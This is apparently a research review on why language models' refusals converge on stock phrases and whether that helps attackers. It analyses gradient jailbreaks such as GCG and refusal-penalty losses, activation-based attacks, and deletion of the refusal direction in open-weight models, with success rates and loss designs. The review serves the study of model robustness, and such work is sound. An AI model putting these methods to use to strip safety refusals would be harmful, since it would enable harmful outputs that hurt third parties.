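Suppose the model starts by using a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4, and that a earns 0.1 more reward. With β at 0.05, the exponential is e², or about 7.39. The ratio rises from 1.5 to about 11.1, which gives probabilities of about 0.92 and 0.08. The result depends heavily on β:

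| β | Factor by which the ratio grows | Probability of a | Probability of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.72 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 7.39 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 |

A reward gap of 0.1 corresponds to a slight preference. Reward models usually assume that people prefer a to b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), and σ(0.1) is about 0.525. Raters therefore only need to choose one of two phrasings 52.5% of the time to produce the collapse in the table. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. In the paper's example, 80% of people prefer one answer, β is 0.1, and the trained model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

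Slocum and colleagues extend the argument to wording. They argue that even if someone has no strong preference between two synonyms, the trained model will choose one of them nearly every time. This is true if there is a slight preference, but with an exact tie the exponential equals 1 and the model keeps its original proportions. Exact ties are probably rare, because a reward model gives every response a numerical score, and even an accidental difference of 0.1 would be enough to make the model choose one synonym nearly every time. For the same phrase to appear in most refusals, the difference would also have to favor that phrase on most harmful requests.

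Researchers differ on which part of the objective is responsible. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL term because its single setting controls both how close the model stays to its starting point and how varied its responses remain. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward and argues that the KL term only resists it. The formula is compatible with both explanations. Without the KL term, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, so the term does preserve some variety, but very little at the usual values of β. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that with a KL term no response that was possible at the start falls to a probability of exactly zero, but a user would never notice the difference between zero and 0.00003.

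Slocum and colleagues propose a separate parameter, α, to control variety. The optimum is then proportional to π₀(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α). In the example above, keeping β at 0.05 and setting α to 0.5 would give the two phrasings probabilities of about 0.56 and 0.44. When they trained a model this way, its short stories varied more than those of a DPO model, which repeatedly wrote about a doctor called Amelia. They tested the method on chat, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, but not on refusals.

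The formula also shows why a model can refuse more often without its refusals becoming more alike. Suppose a model initially uses refusal a with probability 0.3 and refusal b with probability 0.2, and complies with probability 0.5. If both refusals earn 0.2 more reward than compliance and β is 0.05, the model ends up refusing about 98% of the time. The total entropy falls from 1.49 to 1.08 bits, but a still makes up 60% of the refusals and b 40%, so within-refusal diversity hasn't changed. Wording narrows only when training favours some refusals over others. This can happen unintentionally with DPO, because it favours the exact wording of the preferred refusal in each pair. If the preferred refusals all say "I'm sorry, but I can't", the model learns that phrase as well as the decision to refuse.

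### Collapse of meaning rather than wording

Training after pretraining makes models' outputs less varied in general. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced this through Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. They tested 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks, with 16 outputs per prompt. One lexical measure counted distinct n-grams, adjusted for length. For a semantic measure, they used a separate model to turn each output into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how far apart the lists were.

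Semantic diversity fell from 0.32 in the pretrained model to 0.12 and 0.11 in two finished versions, while lexical diversity stayed about the same or rose. In story writing, for example, one version's lexical score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The finished models expressed much the same content in varied words, nearly the opposite of what the stock-phrase account of refusals describes.

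The study's tasks cover summaries, code, reasoning, instructions, stories and contested opinions, but none tests how a model declines harmful requests. Its finding therefore doesn't show that refusals vary in wording, and the counts for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 show that some don't. The finding does show that training an assistant doesn't automatically make its wording uniform, so stock refusals must have a more specific cause. A loss of semantic diversity would also mean little for refusals, since a developer wants all of them to mean no.

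The two finished versions, Think and Instruct, went through the same three stages with different data. Think learned from examples written by only two other models and lost 62% of the original semantic diversity during supervised fine-tuning. Instruct learned from a broader range of sources and had lost 38% by the end of that stage, then another 23% during DPO. This fits the idea that models copy the narrowness of their data and that preference training removes much of the remaining variety. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some variety.

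Reinforcement learning fits the theory less well. Karouzos and colleagues also tested six versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and these kept 93% of the original diversity on average. The developers used no KL penalty at this stage, so the formula would predict the most severe collapse. One likely reason it didn't happen is that many of the rewards only checked whether an answer was correct, so all correct answers scored the same regardless of wording. Training also stops long before the theoretical optimum. Researchers could check whether refusals narrow at the same stages by giving harmful requests to each released checkpoint and comparing the wording of the refusals.

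## Whether gradient attacks profit from predictable refusals

If a model's refusals are predictable, a gradient attacker can list the usual phrases and penalize them in the loss. Attacks with such a penalty have outperformed attacks without one on a range of open models. It is less clear that the penalty caused the improvement, because the same experiments changed other parts of the loss, and attacks that use no list of refusal phrases have made similar gains.

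### Rewarding an agreeing opening

Andy Zou and colleagues introduced the standard loss in 2023, in an attack known as GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). The attacker adds text s to a harmful request x and chooses an agreeing opening a, such as "Sure, here is". The loss is

L_agree = −log p(a | x, s) = −Σ log p(aᵢ | x, s, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

GCG's objective has the same form as the loss in supervised fine-tuning, but GCG keeps the weights fixed and changes the input. Cakar, Guan and Kehe recount in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) that, with a long enough search, GCG succeeded on 100% of harmful requests to Vicuna-7B and 88% to Llama-2-7B-Chat, two open models from 2023.

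The formula contains no refusal phrases, but optimizing it still makes refusals less likely. The probabilities of all possible first tokens add up to 100%, so if "Sure" rises to 90%, at most 10% remains for "I", "Sorry" and everything else. This holds however varied the refusals are. An explicit penalty on refusal phrases can therefore help only if the agreeing opening stays improbable, or if the model produces the opening and then refuses.

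GCG's loss also has a weakness unrelated to refusals. Suppose the model gives the first token of a ten-token opening a probability of 1%, and each of the other nine 99% once the earlier ones are in place. The average loss per token is 0.47. Giving every token a probability of 60% would produce a worse average of 0.51. Yet software that always picks the most likely token would write the whole opening in the second case and would not start it in the first. Zhou and colleagues call this problem token shift. When they examined 50 candidate texts from the end of a GCG search, the one with the lowest loss did not succeed most often.

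### Penalising refusal phrases

The loss that Zhou and colleagues proposed adds a second term:

L = L_agree + α · L_refuse

L_refuse sums a penalty for every listed phrase at every position in the response, so it also discourages a refusal that follows an agreeing opening. The parameter α sets the strength of L_refuse.

To penalize an unwanted token with probability q, Zhou and colleagues used the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − q). The more obvious penalty is the usual loss, −log q, with its sign reversed. This gives log q, which falls as the token becomes less likely. The table compares the two penalties. The "push" is the derivative of each loss with respect to the score from which the model calculates q, and it shows how strongly each loss drives the search to lower that score.

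| q | log q | Push | −log(1 − q) | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Minimizing log q pushes least against a refusal that is nearly certain and most against one that has almost disappeared. The loss has no lower limit. Cutting an unwanted token from 1% to 0.01% lowers it by 4.6, the same gain as raising an agreeing token from 1% to 100%. A search could therefore keep lowering its total loss by suppressing phrases that the model had already stopped using. With the unlikelihood loss, the same cut lowers the loss by only 0.01, so the search focuses on refusals that are still likely.

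The reversed loss can still work in practice. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it with a small weight, penalising one refusal at a time and moving on to the next when progress stalls. It matched or beat an earlier attack on every open model tested.

### Results of the refusal penalty

Zhou and colleagues kept GCG's search method but replaced its loss. They optimised a single text on 25 harmful requests so that it would work on requests in general, and repeated the experiment several times. Most of the requests came from AdvBench, a set of 520 that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. Zhou and colleagues scored the responses in two ways, by searching for refusal phrases and by using a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, a language model fine-tuned to recognise harmful answers.

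On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the new loss did better than GCG under both judges, on average and in the best run. On Vicuna and Mistral, both attacks came close to 100%, so we can't tell from these models whether the penalty helps. Results from five other models are more informative. The table gives success rates on AdvBench in percent, with GCG first and the new loss second.

| Model | Phrase matching | HarmBench classifier |
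|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 24 → 38 | 53 → 64 |
| Llama-3-8B | 53 → 63 | 59 → 62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 → 69 | 40 → 61 |
| Qwen2-7B | 45 → 51 | 65 → 77 |
| Gemma2-9B | 68 → 78 | 56 → 71 |

Zhou and colleagues also tried the same texts on two other sets of harmful requests. Across all fifteen pairs of model and request set, the attack success rate, as judged by the HarmBench classifier, rose by an average of 16 percentage points, with gains from 3 to 35. The extra terms lengthened the average run on Llama-2 by less than 1%.

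### What the penalty adds by itself

These gains don't belong to the penalty alone, because the new loss also gives more weight to the early tokens of the agreeing opening. The weight falls from about 1 for the first token to 0.5 for the last, to counter token shift. (The printed formula would have no effect if taken literally. It multiplies each token's probability by its weight, and the logarithm turns that factor into a constant that the input can't change. Presumably the software weights each token's loss.)

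The right control is an attack with the new weights and no penalty. Zhou and colleagues ran one, but they compare each version with GCG instead, and in their discussion they give no figure for the difference between the control and the versions with a penalty. They stress that the new loss beats GCG at nearly every strength of penalty. This could mean that the penalty is robustly useful, or that its strength hardly matters because most of the improvement comes from the weights. One of the comparisons also uses the best of several runs, which favours versions whose results vary more.

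The list of phrases gives another reason for doubt. Its seven entries include "I cannot", "I apologize" and "I'm sorry", but not "I can't". The ten most common openings that Chae, Jin and Kim counted in Llama-3.1-8B's safe responses all began with "I can't". Llama-3.1-8B still had the largest gain of the five models on AdvBench, from 40% to 61%, though the penalty should have done little to it if it worked by removing phrases one by one. Either the new weights produced much of that gain, or penalising "I cannot" also suppresses "I can't".

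Xu and colleagues provide a partial test of the penalty. One of their comparisons used an agreeing opening, taken from an earlier attack, in which the model admits that its answer is harmful. They call this harmful guidance and consider it counterproductive because it conflicts with safety training. Combining two of their ablations gives these success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Agreeing opening | No refusal penalty | Refusal penalty |
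|---|---|---|
| Admits harm | 65% | 65% |
| Plain | not reported | 100% |

When the opening admitted harm, the penalty made no difference. The rate rose to 100% only when Xu and colleagues changed the opening and added the penalty together, so the rise doesn't support their conclusion that suppressing refusals works better than redesigning the opening. The table lacks the result that would settle this, for a plain opening without the penalty. If that attack also reached 100%, the penalty would be unnecessary. The penalised attack in the first row also included a second stage that discouraged harmless continuations, which makes the lack of any gain more striking. The rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests a test of about 20 requests, each worth five percentage points.

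### How many refusals a list has to cover

A simple model shows when predictable refusals would help. Suppose that a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time and refuses 99% of the time. The attacker's list covers a share f of the refusals, and the search eliminates those completely. The remaining responses keep their proportions, and their probabilities rise until they add up to one. The model then complies with probability

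0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 · (1 − f))

| Share of refusals on the list | Increase in the odds of compliance | Probability of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 1% |
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4% |
| 90% | 10 times | 9% |
| 95% | 20 times | 17% |
| 99% | 100 times | 50% |

Most of the benefit comes when coverage is already high. The first 90% of coverage adds 8 percentage points, while going from 95% to 99% adds 33. A list that misses one refusal in ten is therefore nearly useless. Uniform wording would matter here because it lets a short list reach very high coverage.

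Calculations for two models suggest that a shared first word can be much more dangerous than a shared sentence. GPT-4o's most common refusal sentence made up about 44% of its refusals, and removing it would raise compliance only to 1.8%. In one count, 99.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals began with "I". Removing that token would raise compliance to about 67%, or to 10% if the true share were 91%.

The calculation assumes that removing "I'm sorry" leaves the ratio between the other refusals and compliance unchanged, but that ratio could rise or fall. A model prevented from saying "I'm sorry" might say "I must decline" instead. If other refusals absorbed all the lost probability, compliance would stay at 1% until the list covered every refusal, and varied refusals would be an excellent defence against this penalty.

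Alternatively, the various refusal phrases could share an internal cause, such as the refusal direction. If the search makes "I'm sorry" less likely by weakening that cause, it also makes "I must decline" less likely, whether or not that phrase is on the list. If it reduces every refusal by 95%, compliance reaches 17%, even with only one phrase on the list. In that case, a model with varied refusals would be about as easy to attack as one with uniform refusals.

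Several findings favour a shared cause, though none of them proves it:

- *TAO-Attack* drew its refusals from the target model's own responses. Its authors found that one refusal covered too little, while three or five gave 100% success on both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. With seven, success on Llama-2 fell to 90% and the search took longer. A need for only a few examples suggests that suppressing some refusals suppresses others. But if these models refuse in nearly the same way each time, three examples might cover most of their refusals anyway.
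- *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) used GCG to produce 1,200 texts for Gemma2-2B, each optimised for a single harmful request. Most of them also worked on other requests, although the example it gives of this is modest, at 2% or more of those tested. Most also made harmful answers likelier when the attacker had already written the start of the response. The loss rewards only that start, so the texts must have affected something beyond it.
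- Texts that Zhou and colleagues optimised on one set of requests succeeded about as often on another. They concluded that these texts exploit flaws in the model that don't depend on the particular request.

However, Yoon and colleagues found that a fine-tuning attack worked better when it penalised ten refusal variants instead of one. Covering more variants therefore seems to help somewhat, at least when an attacker can change the weights.

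A direct test would be to train one copy of a model to refuse in a single phrase and another to refuse in many, then run the same search against both, with and without the penalty. If the attacker exploits predictability, the penalty should help much more against the first copy. None of these studies made that comparison.

### Attacks without a list of refusals

If predictable refusals help attackers, attacks that ignore refusal phrases should be much less effective. But some of the largest improvements on GCG have come from relaxing its requirement that the response start with a set phrase of agreement. GCG's loss penalizes a response for not starting with "Sure", even though a model that complies may naturally start with "To" or "Here is".

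Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, identify two needless constraints. The response-pattern constraint is the extra loss that arises when the attacker's target opening differs from the one the model would use if it complied. The token-tail constraint comes from scoring the end of the opening, where a different line break or an extra adjective doesn't affect whether the model complies. Their method states the target opening in the input as guidance and applies the loss only to the opening's first few tokens. It therefore still has a target text but no refusal penalty.

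Yang and colleagues optimised text on one model, tried it on seven others, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and measured success with the HarmBench classifier. They also removed each constraint separately. The table gives the average success rate on the other models.

| Constraint removed | Optimised on Llama-3-8B | Optimised on Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18.4% | 20.5% |
| Token tail only | 14.1% | 18.6% |
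| Response pattern only | 44.8% | 49.3% |
| Both | 50.3% | 49.9% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the response pattern, and removing the token-tail constraint alone made the attack slightly worse. On Llama-3-8B itself, success rose from 31.5% to 85.2%, although the lower figure is unreliable, with a standard deviation of 27.6 points over three runs. The averages also cover widely varying results across target models. Text optimised on Llama-3-8B succeeded on 88% of requests to Vicuna but only 13.5% to GPT-4 and 10.7% to Gemma-7B.

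Compliance may take too many forms to list, as Zhou and colleagues argued, but Yang and colleagues show that an attacker doesn't have to list them. The attacker only has to stop demanding a form that the model wouldn't naturally use.

*Untargeted Jailbreak Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses no fixed target response. Instead, the attack tries to maximise the probability, as estimated by a separate judge model, that the response is unsafe. Gradients can't pass from the judge back to the input because the response consists of discrete tokens. The attack therefore alternates between altering the response until the judge rates it unsafe and altering the input to make the target model more likely to produce that response. Across six open models, its success rate on AdvBench averaged 71.9% after a short search, 23.5 points higher than the best earlier attack.

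That average somewhat overstates the attack's success. Judging by the rates for the best earlier attack, it appears to combine the scores of two judges, the independent HarmBench classifier and the judge that the attack was optimised to satisfy. The attack may also make use of stock refusals. The judge it was optimised to satisfy has learned to tell safe responses from unsafe ones, and if it does so partly by recognising phrases such as "I cannot", the attack penalises those phrases without needing a list of them.

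An attacker can also optimize against the model's activations instead of its output. Cakar and colleagues replaced GCG's loss with the squared projection of the activation onto the refusal direction, (h · r̂)², averaged over selected layers and positions. Four versions of the attack covered different amounts of the network, and a fifth was designed to make the activation point away from refusal. They ran all five against Llama-2-7B-Chat with the same limited number of search steps as GCG. The table shows the share of responses that each judge counted as successful attacks.

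| Condition | Phrase matching | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| GCG | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Five activation losses | 0.76–0.91 | 0.00–0.04 |
| Direction removal | 0.98 | 0.62 |

Measured by phrase matching, the activation losses worked very well, and the version covering every layer and position worked best. Cakar and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal is spread through the network. But the HarmBench classifier labeled hardly any responses harmful, and the version that did best on phrase matching scored only 0.01. The search had found text that stopped the model from using stock refusals but rarely produced a harmful answer. GCG failed in the same way, so the search may have been too short for any loss to succeed.

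### When the judge and the attack share a list

Phrase matching counted 39% of Llama-2's responses as successful attacks even without an attack. This error is especially serious for attacks that penalise refusal phrases, because the penalty can push a model to refuse in words that aren't on the matcher's list, which is then counted as a success.

The new loss tested by Zhou and colleagues did obtain more harmful answers, though it's uncertain which part of it was responsible. All seven phrases in the attack's list would trigger the phrase-matching judge, which used 29 phrases, so the attack could have scored better just by avoiding them. But if that explained the results, the gain should be larger under phrase matching than under the HarmBench classifier. Over the same fifteen comparisons, it was 13 percentage points under phrase matching and 16 under the classifier.

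The judge makes mistakes in both directions. It scored the attacks on Llama-2-13B much lower than the classifier did, and those on Llama-3.1-8B higher. Its list of refusal phrases includes "illegal" and "unethical", so it counts a full set of instructions as a refusal if a warning at the end uses either word. The list also includes "I can't provide" and "I can't assist", but not "I can't accommodate", which begins Llama-3.1-8B's most common refusal. The judge would count that refusal as a successful attack unless another listed phrase appeared later, which probably explains part of the higher score for that model.

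Zhou and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on about 200 responses. Phrase matching agreed with the labels 74% of the time. GPT-4, the HarmBench classifier and the team's own method, which looks for contradictions between the request and the response or between neighbouring sentences, each reached 80%. A majority vote of these three reached 82%. It would still misjudge about 36 of the 200 responses, about four fewer than any of the three alone.

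Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, found larger discrepancies. For GCG on Qwen2.5-0.5B, phrase matching gave a success rate of 93.3%, while GPT-4o as judge gave 62.6%. On Llama-3.2-1B the figures were 68.7% and 39.9%. Adding some randomness to the search raised the phrase-matching score on Llama-3.2-1B to 73.6% but left GPT-4o's about the same, so someone using only phrase matching would have reported a better attack. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, phrase matching failed almost completely because the model seldom used a stock refusal in its reasoning.

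Phrase matching can still be useful for comparing models. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, measured the attack success rates of 79 models with a list of 30 refusal phrases and again with a language model as judge. The two sets of rates had a correlation of 0.86. An error that raises all the rates equally doesn't affect the correlation, so phrase matching can rank models fairly well even when the rates themselves are wrong. However, Helm and colleagues used existing jailbreak prompts that they hadn't optimised against the phrases on the list. Their result therefore gives little reason to trust phrase matching when the attack penalises the same phrases that are used to detect refusals.

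### Larger and newer models

Gradient attacks have been much less successful on larger models, at least with searches of modest length. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, GPT-4o judged GCG successful on 62.6% of AdvBench requests to a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9% to one with 1 billion and 4.0% to one with 20 billion. GCG worked better on requests for harmful code, but its success rate still fell from 66.1% on the smallest model to 12.3% on the largest. These models come from three developers, so differences in training could account for much of the decline.

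Cakar and colleagues compared models in Google's Gemma 3 family, using a faster search that rewards responses that open by agreeing. Phrase matching gave success rates of 100% for the model with 270 million parameters, 58% for 1 billion, 34% for 4 billion and 0% for 12 billion. The first figure is meaningless because the smallest model had become incoherent and the judge counted its nonsense as compliance. The 0% for the largest model is more informative because it means every response contained a listed refusal phrase, but a longer search might have done better.

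Size is only part of the explanation. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna-7B and 54% to Llama-2-7B-Chat, although both models are the same size and started from the same pretrained weights. Llama-2-7B-Chat had received much more safety training. Their own attack, which includes a refusal penalty, reached 100% on Vicuna-13B and 67% on Llama-2-13B, compared with 73% and 53% for an earlier attack. A modern model of moderate size can still be very vulnerable, as they report success rates of 90% or more on Qwen3-8B.

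Results on closed models vary widely. The text that Xu and colleagues optimised on Vicuna-7B succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 8% to GPT-4 Turbo and 4% to Gemini 2 Flash. Zhou and colleagues also succeeded often with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but never with the GPT-4, Claude and Gemini models they tried. Even on GPT-3.5 Turbo, success dropped to zero when they included the usual system message telling the model to be a helpful assistant. Small changes to the input could also defeat the attack on the model they had optimised it for. Nearly 60% of the texts that had succeeded on Llama-2 lost much of their effect when an updated version of the software formatted conversations slightly differently, for instance with an extra space.

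## Whether repeated openings concentrate refusal inside the model

An attacker who has a model's weights can suppress refusals on many topics at once by deleting the refusal direction, without searching for adversarial text. If one deletion is enough because the training refusals repeat the same openings, developers of open models could make the attack harder by varying those openings. The direct evidence for this comes from one small model, and a different training method has made refusal much harder to delete while leaving its wording almost unchanged.

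### Deleting one direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. At several layers and token positions in each model, they calculated a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. They kept the direction that best suppressed refusal when removed and best induced it when added, provided that it otherwise changed the model little.

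The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but they refused far fewer with the direction deleted. Adding the direction made them refuse more. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous. An attacker can make the deletion permanent by editing the weights, without further training or examples of harmful answers.

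The edited Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2% of 159 HarmBench requests, as scored by HarmBench's classifier. The edited Llama-2 7B did so for only 22.6% with its default system prompt, a standing instruction that includes safety rules, but for 79.9% without it. The 79.9% figure is more relevant here, since anyone who can edit the weights can also leave out the system prompt.

Refusing requests for malware and refusing requests for defamation depend on the same direction, which is odd because the requests have little in common. Labunets suggests that the shared element is the first token of the refusals in the training data.

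### Stable rank and the commonest opening

If every training refusal opens with the same token, every example pushes the last-layer activation towards the same stored vector. Labunets measures how concentrated a set of such pushes is by its stable rank. For a matrix M with one vector per row,

sr(M) = (sum of the squares of all entries in M) / (largest singular value of M)²

The denominator is the rows' total squared length along the direction where that total is largest. The stable rank is 1 if all the rows point the same way and 3 if they divide evenly among three perpendicular directions. Deleting the direction with the largest total removes a share 1/sr of the rows' squared length, which is everything in the first case and a third in the second.

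The first tokens of the training refusals also form a matrix, E. It has one row per prompt and one column per token in the vocabulary, and each row contains a single 1, in the column of the token that opens the refusal. For N prompts, the squares add up to N. Rows with different openings are perpendicular, so each squared singular value is the number of prompts that share an opening. This gives the lemma at the centre of the argument:

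sr(E) = N / (number of refusals with the commonest opening) = 1 / (share of the commonest opening)

For 80 prompts it works out as follows.

| First tokens of the 80 refusals | Share of the commonest | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 100% | 1 |
| One in 60 refusals, another in 20 | 75% | 1.33 |
| One in 65 refusals, fifteen others once each | 81% | 1.23 |
| Sixteen, each in 5 refusals | 6.25% | 16 |

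A dataset with sixteen openings can therefore have a lower stable rank than one with two, because stable rank depends on the share of refusals that use the most common opening. In one count, 99.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals opened with "I", which would give a stable rank of 1.005 no matter how much the following words varied.

### From targets to gradients

The lemma describes the targets, while training acts through the gradients, which also depend on what the model already predicts. Stacking the first-token gradients for all the prompts gives

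G = (P − E) Wᵀ

where each row of P holds the model's probabilities for the next token and the columns of W are the tokens' stored vectors.

The model's predictions can cancel much of the variety in the targets. Suppose the model already gives "I" a probability close to 1 on all 80 prompts, and the targets are sixteen balanced openings, one of them "I". The five prompts with "I" as their target produce almost no gradient. Each of the other 75 rows of P − E contains 1 for "I" and −1 for its own target, so the squared entries add up to 150. The largest squared singular value is 80, which gives a stable rank of about 1.9 instead of 16. Adding more openings cannot raise it above 2, because every row with a different target still pushes the model away from "I".

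Labunets observed that the stable rank of the last layer's gradients levels off quickly as the number of openings grows, and attributed this to the fixed predictions. Varied openings should have more effect early in training, before the model has settled on one.

Refusal depends mostly on the middle layers, which the gradient reaches only after passing back through the later ones. Labunets proves that if the later layers multiplied every prompt's gradient by the same matrix, they could change the stable rank by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. A matrix fitted to the measured gradients had a κ of 15.4, which would let the stable rank rise or fall by a factor of about 238, so the limit isn't much help. But in the measurements, the stable rank was only about 2.3 times as high in a middle layer as in the last one, and the ratio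 stayed between 1.9 and 2.5 however many openings there were.

### Whether refusal training creates the direction

To see how training moves the activations, Labunets took 60 harmful prompts at a time from seven datasets and gave OLMo-2 1B one tiny training step on each prompt, undoing it before the next. Steps towards the first token of a refusal moved the activations along the refusal direction on average, while steps towards a jailbroken answer or a random English word moved them the other way. The stable rank of these movements was between about 1 and 3, close to that of the refusal activations (measured relative to the harmless average).

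The main axis of movement only partly matched the refusal direction. In the middle layer where deleting that direction works well, the cosine between the two was 0.56 (1 would mean parallel and 0 perpendicular). The experiment is also weak evidence about where the refusal direction comes from, because it used a finished OLMo model that already had one. A small step towards refusing would probably move along that direction whatever had created it.

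In OLMo's released checkpoints, the pretrained model seldom refused, and deleting its estimated refusal direction had almost no effect. A working refusal direction was present after supervised fine-tuning. Later training stages kept nearly the same direction, but deleting it after those stages removed more refusals. This fits the idea that supervised refusals create the direction, but the stages differ in their data, objectives and length, and Labunets doesn't claim to know which difference matters.

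Other models seem to have a refusal direction before safety training begins. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that three pretrained models refused an average of 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. In two of the three, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, deleting the refusal direction eliminated nearly all of these refusals. Chat training apparently strengthened an existing mechanism.

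Stock phrases could still be responsible, because both models date from after ChatGPT's release and may have learned from its refusals in their pretraining data. The third model, Llama 1 7B, was trained almost entirely on text from before ChatGPT. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, often in short, blunt statements, but deleting the direction didn't stop the refusals. We would expect this if models form the direction by copying stock refusals. But Llama 1 was also less capable, which Kissane and colleagues mention as another possible explanation.

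### Three tests of varied openings

Labunets's first test changed only the targets. It used 80 harmful prompts that OLMo refused with a response beginning with "I", and paired them with short refusals drawn from pools of 1 to 16 openings. The stable rank of the gradients rose overall with the number of openings. This supports the algebra but not yet the claim about robustness, because the test didn't involve training the model on these refusals or attacking it.

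The second test did include an attack, which deleted the refusal direction. The test kept the same model, OLMo, and varied the prompts, using nine sets of 80 prompts from WildJailbreak. The dataset's responses had between 1 and 16 different openings, depending on the set, and OLMo refused the prompts in every set before the attack. In sets with more openings, the activations had a higher stable rank and the attack produced fewer harmful answers, but it reduced the refusal rate only slightly less.

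However, the openings came from the dataset's responses. OLMo's own refusals of the same prompts were much less varied, so the sets may have differed mainly in what the prompts asked for. If WildJailbreak's responses open differently for different kinds of request, a set with sixteen openings also covers more kinds of request, which alone could spread out the activations and make one direction fit them less well. The activations also contain more than refusal. *Minionese* (2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for recognising a request as harmful and for refusing it. Subtracting a harmless average from harmful activations probably mixes the two.

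The third test is the most informative because it keeps the prompts fixed and changes only the refusals. Labunets fine-tuned separate copies of OLMo to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 balanced openings. A model that refuses more often has more refusals to remove, so Labunets compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, the stable rank of the activations was higher, and deleting the refusal direction removed fewer refusals.

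Following two of the copies through training gives an idea of the size of the effect. The largest drop in the refusal rate was 55 percentage points with eight openings and 37.5 with sixteen. Doubling the number of openings therefore left the attack about two thirds as effective at its peak. That is a sizeable difference if it holds up, but there are several reasons for caution:

- If these rates refer to the 40 training questions, they correspond to 22 and 15 lost refusals, a difference of seven. Treated as two independent samples, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in nine. The trend across all five copies makes chance less likely.
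- The copies needed different numbers of training steps to reach the 60% mark, so they differed in more than their openings.
- The attack worked best during a short period of training and less well afterwards, whatever the number of openings. Released chat models have had far more training and are still vulnerable to it. The experiment may therefore not resemble ordinary safety training very closely.
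- The copies started from a model that already refused harmful requests. Some of the new openings may have become memorised responses to chemistry questions that bypassed the existing refusal mechanism, which is different from making that mechanism more robust.

Labunets calculated the refusal direction from the test prompts themselves, which favours the attacker, but allowed the attacker to delete only one direction. If varied openings raise the stable rank from 1.5 to 3, an attacker would naturally delete a few more directions, and removing several defeats more models than removing one. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes a defence against direction removal, cites a broader attack that breaks a safety method that had survived the deletion of a single direction.

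All this supports Labunets's own doubt that varied refusals would be a complete defence. The calculations cover only the first token, and later tokens may add other directions. This matters for extended refusals, where most of the new text comes after the opening.

### Models that already have several refusal directions

Researchers have repeatedly found more than one refusal direction in ordinary released models, even though these models refuse in stock phrases. This suggests that uniform wording doesn't leave a model with only one refusal direction. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) also describes the single-direction account as contested.

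Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. They looked for a vector whose removal makes the model answer harmful requests, with as little change as possible to its answers to harmless ones, and whose addition makes it refuse harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of such vectors. A cone is the set of all combinations of a few perpendicular vectors with non-negative weights, and every combination in it controls refusal.

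Even when two directions are perpendicular, deleting one in an early layer may change how strongly the other appears in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that remain unaffected when the others are deleted, and found several.

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse jailbreaks and analysed how its activations shifted. One dominant direction governed refusal, and smaller ones corresponded to features such as role-play and hypothetical stories. After supervised fine-tuning, a single direction accounted for most of the shift in the final layer, but after DPO the shift was spread over more directions. Pan and colleagues conjecture that DPO's pairs of answers lead to more varied outputs. That would fit Labunets's account, but the two training methods also used different data.

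The most direct evidence about wording comes from Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They calculated a separate direction for each of eleven categories, including hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. The directions overlapped only partly, with cosines typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Adding almost any of them made three models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests.

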